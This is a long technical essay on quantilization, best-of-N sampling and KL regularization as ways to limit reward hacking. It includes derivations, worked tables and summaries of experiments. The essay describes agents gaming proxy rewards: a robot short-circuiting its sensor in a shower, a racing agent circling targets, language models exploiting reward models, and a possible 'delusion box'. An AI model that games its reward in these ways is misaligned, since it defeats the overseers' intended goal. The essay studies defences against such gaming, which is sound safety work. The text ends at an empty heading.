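Taylor's results also cover rules that always take a single plan. If people would choose that plan one time in a million, its density ratio is a million, and its hidden cost could be a million times the base policy's average. If they would never choose it, there is no limit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this problem also affects the natural compromise of adding a bonus for normal behavior to the proxy score and taking the plan with the highest total. When plans vary continuously, as steering angles do, every exact plan has a base probability of zero, so a rule that always picks one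 has no guaranteed limit on its hidden cost, however large the bonus.

### When imitating or maximizing is better

Carey drops the assumption that plans can only be worse than their scores. True value is now the proxy score plus a *hidden reward*, which may be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the base policy. The rationale is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it in the demonstrations.

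Which rule guarantees the highest average true value depends on how large the hidden rewards can be.

| Possible hidden reward of a plan | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximizing or imitating | The larger of (highest proxy score − c) and (base policy's average proxy score − k) |
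| No limit either way | Imitating | Base policy's average proxy score − k |

Taylor's setting is the top row with c = 0. The guarantee weakens quickly as c grows. In the running example with q = 0.1 and k = 0.11, quantilization guarantees 1.97 − 9c, while imitation guarantees 1.097 whatever c is. Imitation therefore has the better guarantee if any plan might be better than its score by more than about 0.097. This is because hidden benefits can mask hidden harms in the base policy's average, and a quantilizer may then concentrate on the harmful plans and drop the beneficial ones. MIRI's announcement lists a similar weakness in quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

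When losses have a limit but benefits don't, maximizing may be reasonable. A maximizer in the running example scores 10, so it guarantees 10 − c, which beats imitation if no plan can hide a loss greater than about 8.9. The hidden loss there is actually 110. (Carey's theorem says that no rule can beat either of the two guarantees in this row. The proof supports only the weaker claim that no rule can beat the larger one, but that is enough to exclude quantilizing.)

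If hidden rewards have no upper or lower limit, any departure from the base policy can be disastrous. Suppose the base policy takes each of two actions half the time, and their hidden rewards are −M and +M, which average zero. A system that takes the first action 60% of the time has an average hidden reward of −0.2M, and M can be as large as you like.

The case for quantilizing therefore assumes that, for the task at hand, plans are rarely much better than they look. This seems plausible for a narrow job with a definite end, such as fixing a machine, but is harder to defend for actions with large and lasting side effects, some of them good.

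### Choosing the cutoff

We can plot each plan as a dot, with its proxy score on the horizontal axis and its hidden cost on the vertical axis. Quantilization works well if most dots lie at the lower left, a thinner band of better plans extends to the right at low cost, and cost rises sharply only for a few dots at the far right. The cutoff is a vertical line, and the quantilizer samples from the dots to its right. A line too far left leaves mostly mediocre plans to sample from, while one too far right leaves only the costly ones. If cost rises steadily with score across the whole plot, no cutoff gives both a high score and a low cost, and the designer needs a better proxy.

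The running example shows the first two problems.

| q | Average proxy score | Average true value | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.207 | 1.097 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.414 | 1.194 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 3.07 | 1.97 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 3.14 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | −7.3 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10 | −100 | 110 |

With q = 0.5, four fifths of the chosen plans are ordinary, while with q = 0.01, one in ten is an exploiting plan. Someone who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement down the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes quantilization because lowering q appears to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

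To choose q from the guarantee, the designer must estimate k, the base policy's expected hidden cost. In the example, k is 0.11, and any estimate between 0.007 and 0.207 makes q = 0.1 the choice with the best guarantee. A higher estimate leads the designer to imitate the base policy, which is safe but gives up some value, while a lower one leads to q = 0.001 and a true value of −100. Underestimating k is easy because small samples often contain no rare disasters. A sample of 500 plans from this base policy would contain no exploiting plan 61% of the time.

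*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Human behavior is the usual answer, but if people almost never succeed at a task, q has to be very small for the quantilizer to succeed, which makes the guarantee weak.

### Many decisions in a row

According to MIRI's announcement, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. This is because density ratios multiply across decisions. Suppose a system makes two decisions and quantilizes each with q = 1/8. A particular pair of actions can then be 64 times as likely as under the base policy. If the system instead ranked pairs of actions and quantilized once with q = 1/8, no pair could be more than 8 times as likely.

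This is harmless if the hidden costs of the separate decisions simply add up, because the expected total is still at most 8 times the base policy's. It is dangerous when the harm comes from the combination of decisions. If a system writes text letter by letter and makes each letter at most twice as likely as a human writer would, a particular hundred-letter passage could still be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely as under the base policy. If that passage is working malicious code, the limit on each letter offers no protection.

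The remedy is to quantilize over whole plans. But then the system has to score a long plan before it starts, and it can't adjust to what happens along the way unless the plan includes instructions for adjusting.

One objection to any agent that settles for good enough is that it might meet its target by building a maximizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such plans are very rare in its base distribution. If people would build a maximizer in one plan out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in a hundred thousand. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds a successor. The bound limits how often a quantilizer chooses to build a successor of a given kind, but it doesn't constrain what that successor later does.

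### Best-of-N sampling as approximate quantilization

The online forum LessWrong's entry on *Quantilization* describes it as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a similar method, *best-of-N sampling*, is widely used with language models. This is the rule tried earlier on the running example, which keeps the highest-scoring of N draws. Here, the base policy is a language model, and a learned *reward model* provides the proxy score.

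Best-of-N can only return a response that appears among its N draws. Each draw produces response a with probability D(a), so a appears at least once with probability at most N × D(a). The density ratio is therefore at most N, and the expected hidden cost is at most N times the base policy's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The bound holds for any way of choosing among the N draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* covers one such variant, soft best-of-n, which chooses at random but favors higher scores.

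By Taylor's optimality result, a quantilizer with q = 1/N has an average proxy score at least as high as that of best-of-N. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always samples from the top 10%, while best-of-10 has a 35% chance of drawing nothing from the top 10% and returning something worse.

Drawing more samples narrows the gap. Take M draws and choose at random among the m with the highest scores. Each draw has at most a 1/m chance of selection, so the density ratio is at most M/m. Best-of-10, a random choice from the top 10 of 100, and a random choice from the top 100 of 1,000 all have the same ceiling of 10, but the larger pools come closer to the exact top 10%. In the running example:

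| Rule with a density ratio of at most 10 | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.28 |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 1.73 |
| Exact quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.97 |

The extra samples take computing time but don't weaken the guarantee. Using them to increase N would weaken it, because the ceiling rises with N. In this example, best-of-N does no better than 1.32 for any N.

### Early experiments

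In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, which they call corrupt. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They proved that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can cut the worst-case loss by more than half. Under that assumption, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

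Their version of quantilization differs from Taylor's. The agent explores every state, picks one uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a share s of all states is corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that at least a share 1 − δ of states passes the threshold. In the worst case every corrupt state passes and is truly worth 0. The agent still earns at least

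δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ))

on average. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √s, which guarantees (1 − √s)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent earns at least about 0.94 of a possible 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can earn almost nothing.

They tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile.

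| Goal tiles | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilizer (δ = 0.2) | Quantilizer (δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.765 |

An agent that chose with equal probability among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles, and then stayed there, would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The quantilizer's results roughly match these averages for two and four goals but are lower for one goal, where with δ = 0.8 it did hardly better than Q-learning. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile stays there. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.32 and 0.45 for two and four goals.

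Randomness alone doesn't provide this protection. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that adds random actions to its policy ends up in the corrupt state nearly every time. If it instead chooses evenly between the two states, it ends up in the honest one half the time. Sampling over policies has the same problem if many high-scoring policies get their reward from one corrupt state. In Taylor's terms, a base distribution that leads to the exploit most of the time already has a large hidden cost, and quantilizing can only multiply it.

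Everitt and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they speculate that a quantilizer might give up that extra score and choose among many winning strategies instead.

Carey tested quantilization with human demonstrations on three simulated tasks. For each task, a neural network learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

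| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill short of the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score, ignoring a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers had a higher true score than the maximizer on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. This doesn't match the theory, which gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, where the hidden reward is never positive.

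Carey notes that the guarantee applies to exact sampling from the top fraction, whereas the network only approximates it from a limited number of demonstrations. In Hopper, 1% of the demonstrations is only about 38. A quantilizer trained this way has better examples than an imitator but fewer of them, so it may copy them less accurately. The experiment used five training runs per method, too few to learn much about rare failures.

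### Best-of-N in language models

*From Curiosity to Caution* describes earlier work in which language models showed the same rise and fall as in the running example when N increased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines reward hacking as this decline. Limiting the hidden cost to N times the base policy's does not prevent the decline, because at N = 1,000 it still allows a thousandfold increase.

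*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N can be optimal with the right N, provided the base model has good *coverage*, meaning roughly that it already gives good responses enough probability for sampling to find them. It also proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large. Choosing N is like choosing q, and both are hard to do without access to the true reward.

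One response is pessimism, which means discounting scores that are uncertain. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this, and prove that its performance is optimal and does not degrade as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* also uses pessimism at the selection step and leaves the reward model unchanged. It reports that combining several reward models, a common alternative, had reduced reward hacking in earlier work without eliminating it. The theory is still developing, and Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reexamine under different assumptions whether best-of-N is suboptimal.

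Pessimism can improve on quantilization only because it uses some indication of which scores are likely to be wrong, which Taylor's proof assumes the designer lacks. If that indication misses an exploit, a pessimistic algorithm may select the exploit as readily as best-of-N does. Quantilization's ceiling on the density ratio holds whether or not anyone suspects the exploit.

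## Whether quantilization's cost bound survives a flawed world model

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. This bound covers a faulty specification, but whether it also covers a faulty world model depends on what the system uses the model for. If the model only ranks plans, the bound holds however wrong the model is. The bound is no longer guaranteed if the system also uses a model to predict what people would do, or which action will bring about a chosen outcome.

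*Harm*, the damage a plan actually does, is a better measure here than hidden cost, the gap between a plan's score and its true value. A worse world model can increase hidden cost, but harm depends only on the plan and the world. In the running example, each exploiting plan does 100 units of harm and the others do none, so the base policy's expected harm is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The inequalities below without a named source are new derivations, short enough to check by hand.

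### When the world model only ranks plans

Suppose people propose the plans, so that the base distribution is their real behavior, and the world model only helps to score the proposals. The quantilizer's probability of choosing plan a is at most D(a)/q wherever the plan lands in the ranking, so

expected harm ≤ base policy's expected harm / q

for every possible ranking, even one from a broken or sabotaged model. The worst ranking in the running example puts the exploiting plans first, the ordinary plans next and the good plans last. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer then averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. That is worse than the base policy's 1.097, but a maximizer using the same ranking would average −100.

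The benefit of quantilizing has no such protection. Let η be the average size of the score error under the base policy, ignoring its sign. The predicted gain is the quantilizer's average proxy score minus the base policy's, and the true gain is the same difference in true value. If q is at most 1/2,

true gain ≥ predicted gain − (1/q − 1) × η

To see why, note that the two gains differ only by the change in average error when the system switches from the base policy to the quantilizer. The switch lowers the probability of plan a by at most D(a) and raises it by at most (1/q − 1) × D(a). The second number is at least as large as the first when q ≤ 1/2, so the average error cannot change by more than (1/q − 1) × η. (For q above 1/2, the correction is η itself.)

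In the running example, η is 0.11, and the predicted gain at q = 0.1 is 3.07 − 1.207 = 1.863. The guaranteed true gain is 1.863 − 9 × 0.11 = 0.873, which is exactly what the quantilizer achieves. If η were above about 0.207, the inequality would no longer guarantee any gain.

Because η averages the model's error over ordinary behavior, it can be small even when a few errors are enormous, as long as the base policy rarely runs into them. One wall that the model treats as open space invalidates the safe-horizon guarantee, but it adds little to η if people almost never walk into it. Everitt and colleagues considered the stricter assumption that observed rewards are never off by more than a small amount, but all their examples violate it.

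Specification error enters the same inequality, because η is at most the average prediction error plus the average specification error. The designer can estimate the first by carrying out ordinary plans and comparing predictions with results, while the second takes someone who can judge the results. Repairing either one helps a quantilizer, which is not true of a maximizer:

| What the designer repairs | Maximizer's true value | Quantilizer's true value (q = 0.1) |
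|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 | 1.97 |
| World model only | −100 | 2.48 |
| Specification only | −100 | 2.48 |
| Both | 3 | 2.98 |

### When the base distribution is itself a model

People cannot propose hundreds of plans for every decision, so a practical quantilizer would probably sample from a model trained on human behavior. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, suggests prompting a language model to describe how a good person would do the task, sampling many answers and returning the best. The base distribution is then also a prediction, of what people would do, and the proof of the cost bound does not cover errors in that prediction.

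The *total variation error* τ is the most by which the learned distribution misjudges the probability of any set of plans. If no plan can do more than C units of harm, the learned distribution's expected harm exceeds the real base policy's by at most τC. Quantilizing can then multiply the total by 1/q:

expected harm ≤ (base policy's expected harm + τC) / q

If a base policy has expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that samples from the exact base distribution has expected harm of at most 0.1. If the worst plan does 1,000 units of harm and τ is 0.001, the limit rises to about 100. Expected harm gets that high if the imitator gives an extra 0.1% probability to such a plan and the plan has the top score, because the quantilizer then picks it at least a tenth of the time. To keep the added term as small as the original 0.001, τ would have to be one in a million, and no test on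 a few thousand demonstrations could confirm that.

The same thing happens in the running example if the imitator produces exploiting plans 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, with fewer ordinary plans to make up the difference. τ is only 0.009, so this is still a close imitation. But the top 10% now consists of 1% exploiting plans and 9% good ones, and the average true value at q = 0.1 is

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−100) = −7.3

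compared with 1.97 for the accurate base distribution. Sampling from the flawed imitator without any selection would still average about 0.19, so here quantilizing turns a mediocre system into a harmful one.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it uses a lot of computing for a small improvement. Someone who wants better biology than a typical biologist produces will draw many answers and keep the best. That rare sample may describe the work of an unusually capable person, whose inventions could have worse side effects. It may also come from something unlike any human example the model has, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

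One commenter replies that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that don't imitate anyone. Quantilizers are supposed to be safer than those systems on tasks where the training data are safe and light selection is enough. The commenter also thinks unsafe training data are a bigger problem than the tradeoff between selection and safety. This seems right about the purpose of quantilizers, but the essay's objection still applies to tasks that need heavy selection, which are the ones where people most want help.

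Another reply argues that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action. The original bound needs only a finite average cost under the base policy. But once the base distribution is a model, an upper limit C is necessary, because without it even a tiny τ can add any amount of harm. The essay's author agreed and doubted that useful limits exist.

Another suggestion in the discussion is to feed the model's outputs back into its training data, so that the work it treats as ordinary improves over time and each step needs to be only slightly better. But these small steps compound. If every round replaced the base distribution with the top 5% of the previous one, five rounds could make a plan 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as likely as at the start. Mixing new outputs with old data would slow the drift. The essay's author also worried that a gradual path could still lead from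 a typical human to a dangerous model.

One way to recover some of the guarantee is to inspect the imitator directly, because the quantilizer's expected harm is also at most the imitator's expected harm divided by q, however closely the imitator resembles people. In the flawed example, a sample of 500 plans would include at least one exploiting plan more than 99% of the time. Inspection fails if the reviewers can't recognize such a plan, which is likely when the specification omits something they hadn't thought of.

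The other way is to make sure the imitator never gives a plan more probability than people do. D(a)/q is then still a ceiling, and the original bound holds. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and if they add up to less than q, the system has too little to sample from and has to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues developed a cautious imitator of roughly this kind in 2022. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends it as the base policy for KL regularization, though the system would then need human oversight, possibly permanently.

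### When the base distribution covers outcomes instead of plans

Some definitions of a quantilizer rank and sample outcomes instead of actions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines one over *outcome lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. This quantilizer gives every available lottery the same base probability and samples from the top fraction q by expected utility. The definition is useful for studying decision rules in the abstract, but the uniform base distribution doesn't describe the behavior of anyone trustworthy. If 5 of 1,000 lotteries are disastrous and score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a disastrous one half the time.

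A better base distribution would use the outcomes people usually bring about, but the system would still need the world model to find an action that produces its chosen outcome. In the maze described earlier, people often reach the goal, so "at the goal" is an ordinary outcome. The world model contains a three-step route through a wall, and the system takes it. The outcome has a low density ratio, but the route's density ratio is infinite if people never try it.

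The bound in this case is

expected harm of predicted outcomes ≤ expected harm of the base distribution's outcomes / q

and it limits the actual harm only if the predictions are right. Quantilizing over outcomes therefore protects against specification exploitation, because outcomes that people rarely produce remain rare among the predictions, but not against model exploitation.

The designer can fix this by having the system choose actions the way people would. The designer runs the world model on the base policy's plans to get a distribution of predicted outcomes, and the system quantilizes over that distribution. It then picks a plan from those predicted to lead to the selected outcome, in proportion to their base probabilities. Each predicted outcome is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, and the relative probabilities of the plans behind it are unchanged, so each plan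 is also at most 1/q times as likely. This holds however wrong the predictions are, because the system is again using the model only to rank things that people do.

### Filters and prompts

A designer might use the world model to reject dangerous plans before the quantilizer sees them. If the filter passes a fraction p of the base distribution, each surviving plan becomes 1/p times as likely, and quantilizing can multiply that by another 1/q:

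expected harm ≤ base policy's expected harm / (p × q)

A filter that rejects one plan in a thousand hardly affects this limit, but one that rejects 90% raises it tenfold. The limit assumes that the filter removes no harm. If it removes a share r of the base policy's expected harm, the limit becomes (1 − r) × base harm / (p × q). This is lower than the limit without a filter only if r is greater than 1 − p, the share of plans the filter rejects. For example, a filter that rejects half of all plans lowers the limit only if it removes more than half of the expected harm.

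Suppose a filter in the running example rejects half of the ordinary plans, perhaps because the model mispredicts them, and passes everything else. At q = 0.1, the average true value falls from 1.97 to 1.13. Removing harmless plans from the pool gives the exploiting plans a larger share of the top 10%, even though the filter doesn't make any dangerous plan look better. A filter that uses the same world model and specification as the proxy score is likely to have this effect, because a plan that wrongly gets a high score will often wrongly pass the filter too.

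A filter could instead take the model's uncertainty into account. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a system that has several theories of how the world works, gives each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The true theory may temporarily look unlikely, but the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. (Here δ is a chosen risk of failure, not the model error of the safe-horizon theorem.) It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every plan at every time satisfies

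true probability of harm ≤ M / (δ × prior probability of the true theory)

where M is found by multiplying each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts for the plan, and taking the largest product. The true theory is one of those compared, so its product is at most M, and dividing by the lowest value its own probability is likely to reach gives the inequality.

A filter could reject every plan for which this limit is too high, but it would have to be very strict. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, certifying that a plan has at most a 1% chance of harm requires M to be at most 0.000005. Even a theory with a probability of 0.00001 would block a plan if it predicted that the plan was certain to cause harm. So p could be tiny, which would make the quantilizer's own bound useless.

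A strict filter does less damage here because every plan that passes it has its own guarantee. Unless the 5% failure occurs, the plan's expected harm is at most 1% of C, whatever p and q are, and the designer can rely on whichever limit is lower. The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the system considers. It also requires the system's definition of harm to include everything that matters, because the filter doesn't check for harms the definition leaves out.

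Prompts raise the same problem as filters. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) observed that language models trained on human text can count as quantilizers, but only with a q as small as the probability that a person would write the prompt. If a person would write a given prompt once in a million texts, a harmful continuation can be a million times as likely after that prompt as in human text generally.

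The designer could answer that the base distribution should be what people write after such a prompt, rather than everything they write. This restores a reasonable q, but the designer then needs evidence that people's continuations of that prompt are safe, and there may be few or none to check. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the related point that asking for an extremely capable person makes bad outcomes more likely even if the system draws only one answer.

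### Sequences of decisions

When a system quantilizes each decision separately, the density ratios multiply, so harm that requires an exact sequence of T actions can reach (1/q)^T times the base policy's. If harms add up across decisions and the decisions are independent, total harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

Whether the choices are independent matters as much as whether their costs add. Suppose a robot passes three junctions, and people turn left at each one 10% of the time. Three left turns lead to a storeroom where the robot breaks things, so people end up there once in a thousand runs. If left turns score higher, a robot that quantilizes each turn with q = 0.1 ends up there every time. The damage in the storeroom adds to any other costs, but the earlier turns determine whether the robot gets there.

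Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, deals with this by limiting how often the system visits each state, not how often it takes each action. The setting is a Markov decision process, and the *occupancy* of a state is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in it. The *occupancy ratio* is the system's occupancy of a state divided by the base policy's. An imagined adversary may attach hidden penalties to states in any way, provided the base policy's average penalty is no more than k. The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest occupancy ratio, so the system chooses the policy that maximizes

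average reward − k × largest occupancy ratio

This is the earlier guarantee, average proxy score minus k/q, with the occupancy ratio in place of 1/q. Kosoy calls the resulting policy *quantilal*. Leaving discounting aside, if visiting the storeroom scores 100 and everything else scores 0, a robot that visits it ρ times as often as people do scores 0.1ρ on average and loses up to kρ. The quantilal policy therefore visits the storeroom no more often than people do if k is above 0.1, and every time if k is below 0.1.

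Kosoy shows that a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, can find the exact policy in polynomial time. Its unknowns are the guaranteed value V and the share of time the system spends taking each action in each state. It makes V as large as possible under these conditions:

1. The shares are not negative and add up to 1.
2. The time spent in each state matches the chance of starting there plus the discounted chance of arriving from other states.
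3. The system spends no time in states that the base policy never visits.
4. For every other state, V is at most the average reward minus k times that state's occupancy ratio.

To recover the policy, divide the time spent on each action in a state by the total time spent in that state.

In the second condition, the chance of arriving comes from the transition probabilities, which Kosoy's program takes as known. If a world model supplies them, the program limits only the predicted occupancy. A robot that mistakes a corridor to the storeroom for one to the workshop can keep every predicted ratio at 1 and still spend its time in the storeroom. The program also puts no separate limit on actions, so, like quantilizing over outcomes, it may choose an action people never take as long as the model predicts that the action leads to familiar states.

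A small error in the transition probabilities does only limited damage. Let δ again be the most by which the world model misjudges the probability of any set of next states, let C be the largest possible harm per step, and suppose the designer has measured the base policy's occupancy in the real world. Then

expected harm per step ≤ largest predicted occupancy ratio × base policy's expected harm per step + γδC / (1 − γ)

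The last term arises because an error of δ at each step can shift the distribution of states by up to tδ after t steps, and discounting averages these shifts to γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.001 and C = 1,000, the term adds 9 units of harm per step. One misplaced wall raises δ to 1, which makes the inequality useless. A designer who distrusts the model could also cap the density ratio of every action at 1/q, so that the (1/q)^T limit would hold whatever the true transitions are.

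Everitt and colleagues take a different approach to long tasks. Their general quantilizer looks for policies that earn their rewards in non-overlapping sets of states. Each state in a policy's set must contribute at least a minimum amount to its reward, so that no policy depends on a single state. The agent then picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy whose set contains it. This favors policies that earn reward in many states, which is desirable because a sensor fault in one state can spoil only a small part of their reward.

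Suppose each policy earns at least δ in total from its set, the sets contain N states altogether, and at most m states have corrupt rewards. The agent's average true reward is then at least δ × (1 − m/N). With δ = 0.5, N = 100 and m = 2, it is at least 0.49 out of a possible 1. The guarantee is weak for tasks in which the agent spends most of its time traveling between rewarding states, because δ must then be close to zero.

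The agent needs to know the value of every policy and the states in which each one earns its reward. Everitt and colleagues have it learn this without a world model by following the policies, but that means trying the harmful ones too. They describe the agent as a theoretical construction that needs too much data and computation for practical use. Estimating the same quantities inside a world model would avoid the dangerous trials, but two policies that seem to earn reward in separate states might in fact depend on the same faulty state.

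### New situations and other agents

Even an exact base distribution and a correct ratio limit don't help if the base policy's past record is a poor guide to the present. The bound applies separately to each situation:

expected harm in this situation ≤ base policy's expected harm in this situation / q

The designer usually knows the base policy's expected harm only as an average over past situations. Suppose that harm is 0.001 in familiar situations and 1 in unfamiliar ones, and that 1% of situations are now unfamiliar. With q = 0.1, the limit on average harm rises from 0.01 to about 0.11. Quantilization still multiplies expected harm by at most 10 in either kind of situation, but the base policy's expected harm is much larger in the unfamiliar ones.

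People may notice that a situation is strange and slow down or ask for advice. A quantilizer that samples their current proposals benefits from this caution, but one that samples from a model of their past behavior benefits only if the model has learned when people become cautious.

The bound also assumes that a plan's harm doesn't depend on how often the system chooses it. A market crash, the accident in MIRI's stock-trading example, can violate this assumption. Say 1% of traders sell when they hear a certain rumor, and the market crashes if more than 5% do. Under the base policy, selling has never caused a crash. If every trader uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks selling highest, 10% of them sell and the market crashes. The designers would have expected no crash, because the bound is ten times the base policy's harm, which was zero. A calculation for a single trader would not have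 revealed the danger either, since one more seller wouldn't cause a crash.

Other agents may also change their behavior on purpose. Suppose a school hires teachers at random from the 10% of applicants whose pupils have the highest test scores. If 1% of applicants have inflated their scores by drilling pupils for the test, they make up at most 10% of those hired. Once applicants learn of the rule, many more have a reason to drill, and those who do may come to fill the whole top tenth. The school still hires each kind of applicant at most ten times as often as they appear in the pool, but the rule has increased the share of applicants who drill.

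In both examples, the inequality still holds if the base policy's harm is measured after everyone has adopted the system or reacted to it. Nobody can measure this before deployment. A gradual introduction could provide some of the measurement, but there may be no warning before the system crosses a threshold like the one in the market example.

Everitt and colleagues identify a similar gap in their own analysis, which assumes that the set of states with corrupt rewards is fixed. They leave open what happens if the agent can influence the corruption, for example by building a "delusion box" that controls what it observes. Such an agent could corrupt rewards that had been accurate, so the share of corrupt states measured beforehand would no longer limit its losses.

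## KL regularization: penalizing distance from a base policy

A quantilizer caps the density ratio of every plan, while KL regularization limits only the KL divergence, which can stay small even when one plan's ratio is very large. KL regularization is a standard part of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's judgments of a language model's responses and then train the language model to get high scores from it. The base policy is the language model as it was before this last step. In the usual version, training maximizes

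average proxy score − β × KL divergence from the base policy

A large β keeps the system close to the base policy, while a β near zero leaves it almost free to maximize reward. Instead of fixing β, some developers choose a target divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it.

### The optimal policy

For a fixed β, the best policy has a simple formula. Write D(a) for the base policy's probability of plan a and s(a) for its proxy score. Then

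π\*(a) = D(a) × exp(s(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of D(a) × exp(s(a)/β) over all plans, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is optimal, solve the formula for s(a) and substitute the result into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The base probabilities cancel, leaving

objective = β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

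Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update. The base policy is the prior, and exp(s(a)/β) is the evidence that the reward function provides about each response. A smaller β gives that evidence more weight. Without the penalty, the optimal language model would produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function, and that people still would not want such a model.

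Wrong scores become wrong evidence. The proxy score is the sum of true value, prediction error and specification error, so

exp(score/β) = exp(true value/β) × exp(prediction error/β) × exp(specification error/β)

In the formula, an error of either kind changes a plan's weight exactly as much as an equal amount of true value does. In the running example with β = 5, an exploiting plan's true value of −100 would by itself divide the plan's weight by e²⁰, but the error of 110 multiplies it by e²². Before division by Z, the plan therefore has about seven times the weight it had under the base policy.

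### Why the size of a score matters

KL regularization does badly in the running example.

| Setting | Good plans | Exploiting plans | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.097 |
| β = 10 | 11.8% | 0.24% | 0.99 |
| β = 5 | 14.0% | 0.57% | 0.70 |
| β = 2 | 21.4% | 7.1% | −5.8 |
| β = 1 | 7.5% | 83% | −83 |
| β = 1, scores capped at 3 | 44.6% | 0.45% | 1.44 |

Without the cap, no value of β beats the base policy. This is because the odds between two plans are their base odds multiplied by exp(score difference/β), a property of the formula that *GARDO* (2025) also uses to explain reward hacking. A good plan scores 2 more than an ordinary one, and an exploiting plan scores 9 more. Relative to an ordinary plan, a β that doubles the odds of a good plan therefore multiplies the odds of an exploiting plan by 2^4.5, or about 23.

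Quantilization uses only the ranking of plans, so it doesn't matter how far the exploiting plans outscore the rest. A quantilizer with q = 0.174 makes exploiting plans 5.7 times as likely as the base policy does, the same as KL regularization with β = 5. But the quantilizer picks good plans 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the KL-regularized policy, and its average true value is 1.56 rather than 0.70. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.68 nats, compared with 0.014 for the KL-regularized policy. Someone monitoring the divergence would think the KL-regularized policy was almost fifty times closer to the base policy, although both choose exploiting plans equally often.

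If the exploiting plans scored 100 instead of 10, the quantilizer would behave as before, but KL regularization with β = 10 would choose them 95% of the time.

Capping scores at 3 helps because the exploiting plans then only tie with the good ones. As β falls toward zero, the policy approaches a random choice among the plans that score 3, and its true value approaches 1.97, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The cap does no harm here because only the exploiting plans score above 3, but a designer would not normally know that.

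### An average limit compared with a cap

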